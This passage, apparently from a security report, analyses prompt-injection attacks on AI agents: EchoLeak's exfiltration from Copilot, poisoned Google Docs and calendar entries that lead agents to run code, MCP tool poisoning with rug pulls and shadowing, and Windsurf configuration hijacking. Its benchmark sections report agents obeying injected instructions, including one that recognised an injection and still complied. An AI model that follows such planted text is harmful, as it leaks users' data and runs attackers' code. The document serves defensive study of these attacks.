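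That concession applies more to the data source than to the MCP server, which Sentry also provides. Sentry cannot tell which errors are false, but it decides how its server passes them to an agent. The server could remove the formatting from an error's text and return the text in a field labelled as external, separate from Sentry's own advice. A false resolution would then no longer look like part of the template. This would be worth doing, but it would not be a full defence, because the model would still receive the attacker's words in its context. The agents in Tenet's tests ran the command despite a general warning about untrusted data.

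Labels also fail once another model has rewritten the text. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors and suggests fixes. In the August demonstration, Seer read a planted error and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor received the finding through the MCP server and ran the malicious package. Labelling the analysis as Sentry's would have been accurate, but would have made the attack more convincing.

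The agent's maker is better placed to prevent these attacks than either the data source or the MCP server, because its software handles both the tool result and the call that follows. Invariant Labs places the GitHub flaw in the agent system and argues that GitHub alone cannot fix it by changing the server. SC Media reports similar advice from Tenet, which recommends never letting a tool's output determine which commands the agent runs. Taken literally, that would rule out much of what developers want, because an agent asked to fix the errors in Sentry has to act on what they contain. A workable version would let an error determine which file the agent opens and edits, but would require separate approval before the agent installs a package or contacts a new server because of it.

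User approval also works less well in the Sentry case than in the GitHub case. The owner of the Pac-Man game could have noticed that the agent wanted to open an unrelated private repository. A developer who has asked for a fix and sees a diagnostic command, apparently recommended by Sentry, has much less reason to object. The agent's maker could help by having the approval prompt show that the package name appeared only in an error report, which anyone on the internet could have sent. The developer would then know what to check.

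The user, or more often the employer, decides what the agent can reach. In the GitHub case, they can give the agent a token that works for only one repository. A narrower Sentry token would not have stopped agentjacking, because the attacker wanted access to the developer's computer, not more access to Sentry. To limit that kind of attack, they can run the agent in an isolated environment that holds no cloud keys or personal credentials and can connect only to approved addresses. A malicious package could still damage the project inside that environment, but there would be little for it to steal and no easy way to send it out.

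It would be unfair to leave this to individual developers, who would have to know that a key in their website's source code lets strangers send text to their coding agent. Agent makers can make the isolation and the approval rules the default, and employers can issue narrow credentials. Those credentials matter most when nobody is there to read an approval prompt, as in the automated pipelines where Tenet's attack also worked and in projects that start an agent whenever someone files an issue, as Cline's did.

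## Zero-click attacks: EchoLeak, a shared document and a calendar entry

In the GitHub and Sentry attacks, the developer asked an agent to open the list that held the attacker's text. An attacker is more likely to succeed if the agent comes across the text while looking for something else and the victim never learns that it exists. Researchers have demonstrated this with an email, a shared document and a calendar entry, and each team called its attack zero-click. The email attack, EchoLeak, worked on a Microsoft product with its default settings. The other two also needed tools and permissions that the user had added.

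### How an email reached Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material. Before the model writes an answer, the software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone can email an employee, so outsiders can add to the material Copilot searches even though only employees can ask it questions.

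The startup Aim Security took about three months to reverse engineer Copilot, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the research team's own account, describes how an attacker emails instructions to an employee and waits for Copilot's search to pick up the message.

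The search picks up only text that resembles the employee's question. Many retrieval systems measure resemblance by converting each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a question q and a passage c, a common measure is

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

which approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point in the same direction. An email about one subject will score well on only a few questions. But these systems usually split a long text into chunks and score each chunk separately. An email with m chunks gets into the context if

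max(cos(q, c₁), …, cos(q, cₘ)) ≥ t

where t is the lowest score the search accepts for that question. Adding chunks on other subjects can raise the maximum but never lower it. Aim therefore wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary office matters, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated its instructions in each section. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so these formulas describe a typical system. Copilot did retrieve the email when the researchers asked about various topics, though Aim gives no rate.

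The email also had to get past a classifier Microsoft had trained to keep prompt injections away from the model. Aim worded the instructions as a request to the employee, and the classifier let them through. Ravia points out that such text is inherently hard to detect, because a reader could easily take it for instructions to the recipient.

### How the data left

Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim used Copilot's answer to get the data out. The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The server would receive the text when a browser opened the address.

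Aim's first version of the attack required the employee to click a link. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove external links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual link syntax and missed another that the text format allows. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically when it displays the answer.

Another protection, the Copilot page's content security policy, at first blocked the image. The policy lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. Microsoft's own sites were, and Aim found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address on request, but this route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation, so by approving Teams as a source of images, Microsoft had in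 effect approved every address that Teams would fetch. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, sending the stolen text with the request.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it normally cites. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), says the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

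The attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the employee and the organisation. That is much less than everything the employee can open, but Copilot retrieves material based on the employee's question, so someone who asks about salary reviews will have salary documents in the context.

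Aim calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Willison had been keeping a list of products affected by such attacks since 2023, and he describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. This is hard to reconcile with Reddy and Gujral's statement that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious item or the attacker could steal only certain kinds of data.

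### What Microsoft fixed

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, and Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". Customers did not need to install anything, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

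Microsoft said it had updated its products and was adding further protections, but it did not describe the changes. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images and the kind of link Aim used from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft "reportedly" introduced options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. They relied on public information and ran no experiments, so their paper does not independently confirm the attack or the fix.

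They also compare possible repairs. If Copilot never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail at the start, but Copilot would give worse answers to an employee whose project involves a new supplier. A stricter image policy would disrupt users less, and the authors expect it would stop the automatic leak. An attacker who found another way to get the data out could still use the same email.

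Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on the ten-point Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5, according to the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's score was higher because the company judged that the attack crossed from one component into another and could slightly affect data integrity, while NIST counted only the loss of confidentiality. In the same record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted no exploitation. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that he had no evidence of anyone targeting them.

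A year later the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot and named it SearchLeak. Like EchoLeak, it combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. The Next Web reports that attackers could steal emails, calendar entries and files from a victim who clicked one link on a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this flaw too.

### A shared document and an allow-listed interpreter

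EchoLeak could steal only text, but the security company Lakera demonstrated an attack that ran a program on the victim's computer. The target was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The victim, a developer, had connected Cursor to an MCP server for Google Docs so that the agent could look up specifications, and had put Python on Cursor's allow list, the list of commands the agent may run without asking.

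Google lets people share a document without notifying the recipient, and the document then turns up in the recipient's searches. An attacker can share many documents with titles like "Meeting Notes" across a company and wait. When the developer asked Cursor for the latest technical requirements, the agent retrieved one of the attacker's documents. It followed the instructions inside, downloaded a script from a public web page and ran it with Python.

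The script collected the developer's cloud keys, code repository credentials and Google Docs server tokens. It also set up a connection that the attacker could use to return later. Because the script was on a separate page, the attacker could change what all the documents did by editing the script once.

Lakera showed the attack on video but did not give a success rate. It notes that an attacker can keep adjusting the instructions offline until they work reliably on Cursor. Researchers at NVIDIA have described the same general pattern, in which untrusted content can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on a developer's machine.

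By default, Cursor asks before it runs any terminal command. Developers get tired of approving each one, and Cursor makes it easy to add Python to the list of commands that run without approval. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever code it receives. Unlike a command that only lists the files in a folder, it can also delete them or send them to a stranger. Allowing Python without approval therefore allows nearly anything the developer's account can do. According to Lakera, allow-listing a single Python script in Cursor permits all Python code. Even if Cursor allowed scripts individually, this would give little protection if the agent could edit an approved script.

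Cursor has since tightened its approvals after a separate flaw, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security This Week* (2026). The editor now asks for the user's approval before running any command it cannot classify, and Cursor warns users in its security guidelines not to rely on allow lists as a barrier. An attacker can make a harmless command dangerous by changing the environment it runs in. Other attacks work without a permissive allow list because the injected text gets the agent to rewrite its own MCP configuration.

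The Google Docs server had no flaw for its author to fix. It searched the documents that the developer's account could open and returned the text of one of them, as it was supposed to. An access check would have passed, because the attacker had shared the document with the developer. Lakera concludes that "a secure MCP does not guarantee secure MCP interactions". A company could review all of the server's code, find nothing wrong and still be exposed.

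A company can do more about this than about false Sentry errors, because Google knows which account shared each document. Lakera recommends that administrators accept documents only from trusted domains. That would block documents from strangers, but not from an attacker who had taken over a colleague's or partner's account. Lakera also recommends keeping interpreters off the allow list and screening the text that passes between the server and the agent. It sells a product that does this screening.

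### A calendar entry and a local command tool

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX described a similar combination of tools in Claude Desktop. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* concerns the app's extensions, which are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. LayerX and the security firm Koi both found that these extensions run without the kind of sandbox that keeps Chrome extensions away from the rest of the computer. They can read files and run commands.

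Researchers at LayerX connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the user's computer. They created a calendar entry with an ordinary title and plain instructions to download and run some code. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude used Desktop Commander to carry out the instructions in the entry.

An outsider could deliver such an entry as an invitation. According to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, the security company Miggo had shown a month earlier that calendar invitations could leak private data through Google's Gemini.

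LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and rates its severity 10 out of 10. Roy Paz, who led the research, told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned that score himself (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). LayerX does not explain how it counted the users. The attack needs a source that outsiders can write to and a tool that can run commands, and many people who have installed one of the 50 extensions may not have both. The number of people at risk from a calendar entry is therefore probably smaller than 10,000, perhaps much smaller.

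Anthropic declined to fix the problem, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the user must have installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advises people to take the same care with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

LayerX's report mentions no such permission and says the attack triggers no confirmation prompt. Both accounts can be true if the researchers had already allowed Desktop Commander to run without confirmation. Embrace The Red's 2025 tests support this explanation, because Claude Desktop prompted the user before each call to an outside tool at that time. Paz blames the product's design. He says in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that Copilot and the AI browsers Atlas and Comet ask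 the user's permission before going beyond an explicit instruction, while Claude may pass data from one extension to another without asking.

Anthropic has a fair point that somebody who installs a tool for running commands and turns off its approval prompts has accepted a good deal of risk. But the permission covers every call to the tool, whatever the reason for it. A user who wants Claude to build a project on request also lets it run code because of instructions in an invitation, probably without meaning to.

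The specialists CSO Online interviewed disagree about who should act. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, argues that agents exist to chain actions and that employers should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber replies that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped the extensions without one. Lambros's argument is stronger, because an agent can still chain tools inside a sandbox. Paz expects such a change to take weeks and require a redesign.

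BeyondMachines reports that Anthropic patched several of its own extensions after researchers found that they let an attacker insert commands. The company thus takes responsibility for flaws in individual servers but leaves users responsible for dangerous combinations of working servers. Lakera's attack also used such a combination. Users can't easily judge these combinations because they seldom know who can write to the sources each server reads.

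### How far the label "zero-click" holds

The three attacks differ in how much they asked of the victim.

| Attack | What the attacker did | What the user did | What had to be set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Sent a long email | Asked Copilot a question close to one of the email's subjects | Nothing beyond the default settings |
| Lakera's shared document | Shared documents with generic titles and put a script online | Asked Cursor to find a project document | A Google Docs server, and Python on the allow list |
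| LayerX's calendar entry | Wrote instructions in a calendar entry and put code online | Asked Claude to check recent events and "take care of it" | A calendar connection and a command tool that, according to Anthropic, the user had allowed to run without prompts |

These attacks are zero-click in the narrow sense that none of these users clicked on anything malicious. But each user had to ask the agent for something, whereas a zero-click attack on a phone can succeed as soon as a message arrives.

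Gruss compared EchoLeak to those phone attacks and told Goldman that Copilot scans email in the background, but his team's report describes Copilot retrieving the email in response to a question. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume that the victim uses Copilot "at least occasionally". These written accounts are more detailed and are consistent with each other, so the email most likely did nothing until someone asked Copilot a question that matched it.

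EchoLeak still has the best claim to the label, because many everyday questions could set it off. If each question has a chance r of retrieving the email, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of n questions does so is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each question had a 1% chance of retrieving the email, an employee who asked 200 questions would have an 87% chance of retrieving it at least once. These numbers are invented, since Aim published no rate, but they show why an attacker can be patient. Even after retrieving the email, the model must still follow its instructions for the attack to work.

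The label "zero-click" fits LayerX's attack least well. LayerX says the attack requires no user interaction, but its report quotes the user request on which the attack depends, which told Claude to act on whatever the calendar contained. Running the code would have been reasonable if the user had written the calendar entry. Claude's mistake was to treat the entry as the user's own without checking who had written it. The developer in Lakera's attack made a more ordinary request and did not leave the agent to decide what to act on, but had already allowed Python to run without an approval prompt.

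Official scores are also inconsistent about what counts as user interaction. Both assessors of EchoLeak recorded that it needed none. SearchLeak needed a click on a link. Microsoft lowered its score to 6.5 because the user had to act, but the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 and recorded no interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) divides attacks on coding agents more finely, into those that need no click, need one click, run automatically or run after a delay.

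Employers also need to know which settings an attack depends on, because those determine who can stop it. Training staff to avoid suspicious links and attachments would have prevented none of these three attacks. A company could have stopped Lakera's script from running without approval by taking Python off the allow list, and it could have kept Desktop Commander off computers where Claude reads a calendar. But Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, so customers had to rely on Microsoft, which took five months to fix it.

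## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

An attacker who controls an MCP server can put instructions in its tool descriptions, which the client loads when it connects. The attacker's text is therefore already in the context when the user types a request, whereas the email, shared document and calendar entry had no effect until an agent looked them up. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool.

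Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning. The company demonstrated it on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to copy the contents of two private files into an extra parameter. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers, and an SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not display the key it was about to send.

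### Why a description acts before any call

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, so the client has to give it those descriptions before it can choose. Legitimate descriptions often include instructions, such as when to use the tool or which other tool to call first. A malicious instruction that would look out of place on a web page about gardening can therefore pass for ordinary documentation in a tool description.

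Where the text appears may also help the attacker. Claude Desktop placed tool descriptions among the operator's own instructions, although a stranger's description should count only as data. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) found that instructions in an incoming message were slightly harder to make work than similar ones in a tool description. The researchers suggest that models may give tool outputs, such as the message, less authority, but they did not test this explanation.

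*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clients show tool descriptions on a settings page during setup, but users typically do not see them in full when a tool runs. Approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline include every parameter, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values. The MCP specification does not require clients to check the descriptions that servers send. Approving a tool, even a calculator, therefore lets its author write part of the agent's prompt.

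### Poisoned descriptions, rug pulls and shadowing

A poisoned description contains instructions that serve the attacker and are unrelated to the tool's stated purpose. The calculator's description was malicious from the start, so anyone who read all of it before installation could have rejected the tool.

In a rug pull, the server offers a harmless description until the user has approved the tool, then replaces it. A client can detect this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and comparing it at each connection:

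load the tool ⇔ H(current description and schema) = H(approved description and schema)

Invariant Labs recommends this kind of check. It catches every change but cannot distinguish an attack from a corrected typo, so someone still has to read the new text. It also does not detect a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it.

In shadowing, a tool description on one server changes how the agent uses a tool on another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with a calculator tool. The calculator's description contained an instruction to redirect all email to the attacker. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The agent needed to call only the trusted tool, so a list of the tools it had used would show nothing unusual.

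An attacker can combine a rug pull, which delays the malicious instructions, with shadowing, which makes them affect a different tool. Invariant Labs did this in its WhatsApp demonstration.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 the researchers connected Cursor to a WhatsApp MCP server, which let the agent read chats and send messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The first time their server started, its tool's description was harmless. The second time, the description contained instructions about WhatsApp's sending tool, and Cursor did not ask the user to approve the changed tool again.

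The instructions took effect when the user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The model replaced the recipient's number with the attacker's and included the chat history it had already fetched. WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection because the attacker was now the recipient.

Cursor asked for confirmation, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message appeared to contain only a short greeting. The stolen text was out of view to the right, with no visible scrollbar or other sign that the message continued, though a careful user could have found it.

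Isolating the malicious server would not have helped, since it only had to supply a tool description. Asking for approval of the changed description could have exposed the attack. The WhatsApp server could also have required separate confirmation before sending to a number outside the user's contacts. Invariant Labs gives no success rate, but it describes the set-up in enough detail for others to try the attack.

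Two days later the company added an experiment without a malicious server. A WhatsApp message containing instructions got the agent to leak the user's contacts. This was indirect injection, as with the GitHub issue, and checking tool descriptions would not stop it.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until the user says a particular phrase. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that contains instructions for the model to forward the whole conversation when the user says something common, such as "thank you". Someone who tries the tool without using the phrase would see it behave normally.

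### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In a 30 June post, Microsoft (2026) described how attackers could use a rug pull to steal a company's financial records. In its example, a finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can consult the company's list of approved suppliers, use Outlook, and check bank details through an outside MCP server. The team approves that server without a separate security review.

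A later update leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged but adds instructions to its full description. These instructions tell the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next bank check, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the configuration does not require new approval when a description changes, the instructions take effect immediately. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent retrieves the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends the summary to the outside server. The server returns a plausible answer and forwards the summary to the attacker.

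Microsoft says the scenario reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against a growing range of companies' agents. The post does not document a particular theft, since it names no affected organisation and gives no count. In the scenario, the attack works because the company approved a tool once and then accepted whatever its supplier later wrote. Microsoft reports no flaw in Copilot.

Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt. It also advises companies to enable only the tools an agent needs and to require human approval for access to financial data. Its data loss prevention software, which inspects the contents of outgoing calls, could block the summary even if nobody noticed the new description, but only if it recognised the summary as sensitive. The post partly advertises such products, but companies can follow the advice on reviewing descriptions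 without buying them.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of these attacks, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each test put a poisoned tool in the system prompt next to a server's legitimate tools, then gave the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model chose a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The success rate was the number of successful attacks divided by the number of valid outputs across 1,348 test cases.

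The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. The study's 20 "models" were 16 distinct models, with four Qwen3 models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. All of them are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the risk with a current model.

Attacks that changed one parameter of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, had the highest average success rate, at 46.7%. The researchers suggest that such changes are harder for models to detect because the call itself still matches the request.

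Wording also made a large difference. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from a benchmark that hides them in tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions. These succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions. The researchers attribute the gap to a missing trigger, since an instruction that is always in the context has to specify when the model should act on it. A low attack success rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can resist poisoned descriptions.

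MCPTox recorded only which tool calls a model chose, without a client that might have blocked them. Two studies from 2026 examined the software around the model.

### What the client changes

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested four poisoned tools on seven clients in November 2025. The tools tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a link with a disguised address, and download and run a script. In the table, a result is "safe" if the client or its model prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack met limits or warnings, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

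| Client | Model | Private files | Activity log | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
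| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Cursor did worst, but it is unclear from the test how much of that was due to Cursor and how much to the models it selected. The three clients that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a fairer comparison, and none of them was unsafe in any test. Some of their differences came from the interface. Claude Code counted as safe from disguised links because the researchers found it could not create them in a terminal, while Continue showed the real address when the user hovered over the link.

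In their threat-modelling paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the model. The results in the table don't establish this, because they did not compare several models in each client. They also credit the model's refusals for many of the safe results. Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions before accepting them, and the other two checked them only partially.

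### Which frameworks resisted, and why

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) of the software company Dynatrace separated the two influences more cleanly. They tested 18 models with 12 frameworks in July 2026. A framework is a library for building agents, and it passes the tool descriptions from the MCP server to the model. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included for comparison.

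Each combination of model and framework went through 45 scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. The agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server, standing in for the attacker's, recorded anything the agent sent it.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of that total. The 2.8% figure understates the danger because many other agents called tools on the malicious server, which the attacker would also own in a real attack. In these runs, that server recorded the calls without passing anything on.

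Nine frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence:

- AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Its software rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, although the models still wrote them.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name. Fourteen scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, so 250 runs ended before the model received the description. Without those runs, the rate would be 25%, close to that of the nine frameworks above.
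- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools as Python code, and the researchers think this bypasses safety training based on more conventional tool definitions.

Pydantic AI's advantage may come partly from how the test was set up. For five other frameworks, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool whenever names clashed. Without this step, the software would have failed or dropped one of the tools. In ordinary use, some of those frameworks might also have blocked the same attacks by accident.

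No framework inspected the descriptions. The researchers built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately referred to another tool. Scanning can stop the crudest attacks, but it misses instructions outside the description and many that are worded less directly.

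Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain said its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, another of its agent frameworks, because AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

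Microsoft's answer is hard to reconcile with its June advice to treat every MCP server as part of the supply chain and review its updates. A framework can reasonably let users decide whom to trust, but it could still compare a tool's description with the earlier version and alert them to changes. None of the 12 frameworks offered this.

### Do more capable models obey more often?

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more susceptible, and they argue that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, where turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate for all four sizes, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

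The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for the 8-, 14-, 32- and 235-billion-parameter versions were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so they did not rise steadily with size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 34.3%, was also less susceptible than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 61.8%.

A weak model may escape an attack because it loses track of the attacker's instructions. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a 20-round task and a tool description that told them to call a malicious tool if a certain damaged string appeared. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in early rounds but soon stopped.

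The smaller model called the malicious tool about 90% of the time when the researchers began its reasoning with a phrase about damaged text. They then developed triggers that lead a model to write such a phrase itself. Tests with a single request can therefore overstate how well a simple poisoned description works during a long job, but long jobs don't reliably protect against an attacker who prepares better triggers.

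Among newer models, greater capability does not consistently increase the risk. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3, which also did worse than a much smaller Mistral model from the same generation.

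The researchers conclude that each company's safety training matters more than a model's size or age. This is plausible, but they did not observe the training, and all 45 scenarios build on published techniques that some models may have been trained on. Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from carrying it out. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the injection and still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

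A single score is a poor basis for comparing models. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in the framework study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure whether each model could complete its tasks without an attack, so a low rate could partly reflect a model's trouble using the tools.

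Attacks designed for one purpose can succeed far more often than these averages. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a poisoned tool description to make agents send a record of each finished job to the attacker's logging tool. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B with five MCP servers. In the 18 combinations of model and server where the tools worked properly, the attack succeeded in 62.64% to 100% of runs. By comparison, GPT-OSS-120B's average in the framework study was 38.1%.

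Hu and colleagues did not test the newest Claude models, so their results do not contradict the low rates above. Their attack also needs a client that lets the agent call the logging tool without separate approval. But in 16 of the 18 combinations, the share of legitimate tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. A user who checked only whether the agent finished the job would have little reason to suspect that it had also sent the attacker a copy.

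## Injected text that installs a new tool: Windsurf and the Codex instruction file

In the attacks through tool descriptions, the user had connected the attacker's server to the agent. Injected text can instead get the agent to add the server. With the STDIO transport, adding a server means writing a command into a configuration file, and the client then runs that command. Text on a web page can therefore let an attacker run a program on the user's computer.

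In April 2026 the security company OX Security described an attack in which injected text installs a new tool in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. OX Security blamed the design of MCP, and Anthropic disagreed. In October Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported finding a file on a customer's computer that was written to do much the same to OpenAI's Codex.

### A configuration entry is a command

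The entry for a local MCP server contains a command, made up of a program's name and its arguments. The client has to start the program to check whether it responds as an MCP server should. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the program is not an MCP server, the client returns an error, but the command has already run.

OX's researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users enter a command for their own server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any command users entered ran on the machine hosting the tool, even when no MCP server started.

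This is harmless while only the computer's owner can write the entry, since the owner could run the same program anyway. But coding agents are built to edit files, and one that can edit the MCP configuration file can in effect run any program, unless the client asks the user before starting a new server.

Cursor had a flaw of this kind in 2025 (CVE-2025-54135). The editor asked for approval before its agent changed an existing configuration file, but not before the agent created a new one. In a project without an MCP configuration, injected text could therefore get the agent to create one containing the attacker's command. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. The paper *Cuckoo Attack* (September 2025) describes the general pattern, in which an agent follows guidelines from an untrusted website and writes the attacker's payload into a configuration file. The payload then runs whenever the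 user invokes a normal function that depends on the file.

### How the Windsurf attack worked

In OX's account, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf requests content from the site, the site returns text that differs from what a browser shows, so a developer who read the page first would find nothing wrong. The text Windsurf receives contains an instruction to add a server to its MCP configuration. Windsurf proposes the edit without showing the user what will change, then modifies the file. It immediately starts the new "server", which runs the attacker's command.

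The victim had chosen to use a prompt, not to install a program. Windsurf treated the change to its MCP configuration like any other edit, even though it determined what would run on the computer.

Other accounts leave out the copied prompt. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* says the attack needed "zero user interaction". The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), says that after Windsurf processes attacker-controlled HTML, commands run "without further user interaction", which allows for an earlier action by the user. OX's version is the best evidence because OX discovered the flaw and gives the steps. In that version, the victim had to give Windsurf the prompt but did not have to approve the command.

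The severity score follows the stricter reading. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists a score of 8.0, with user interaction marked as "none". The standard CVSS formula shows how much that choice matters:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.45

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place. U is 0.85 if the attack needs no user action and 0.62 if it does. Counting the copied prompt as user interaction would lower the score from 8.0 to 7.3, which is still "high". The difference matters more to an employer, who can tell developers not to paste prompts from unfamiliar websites but cannot train them to avoid an attack that needs no action. The record also lists the loss of confidentiality as low, which is hard to defend because a program running as the user can read the user's files.

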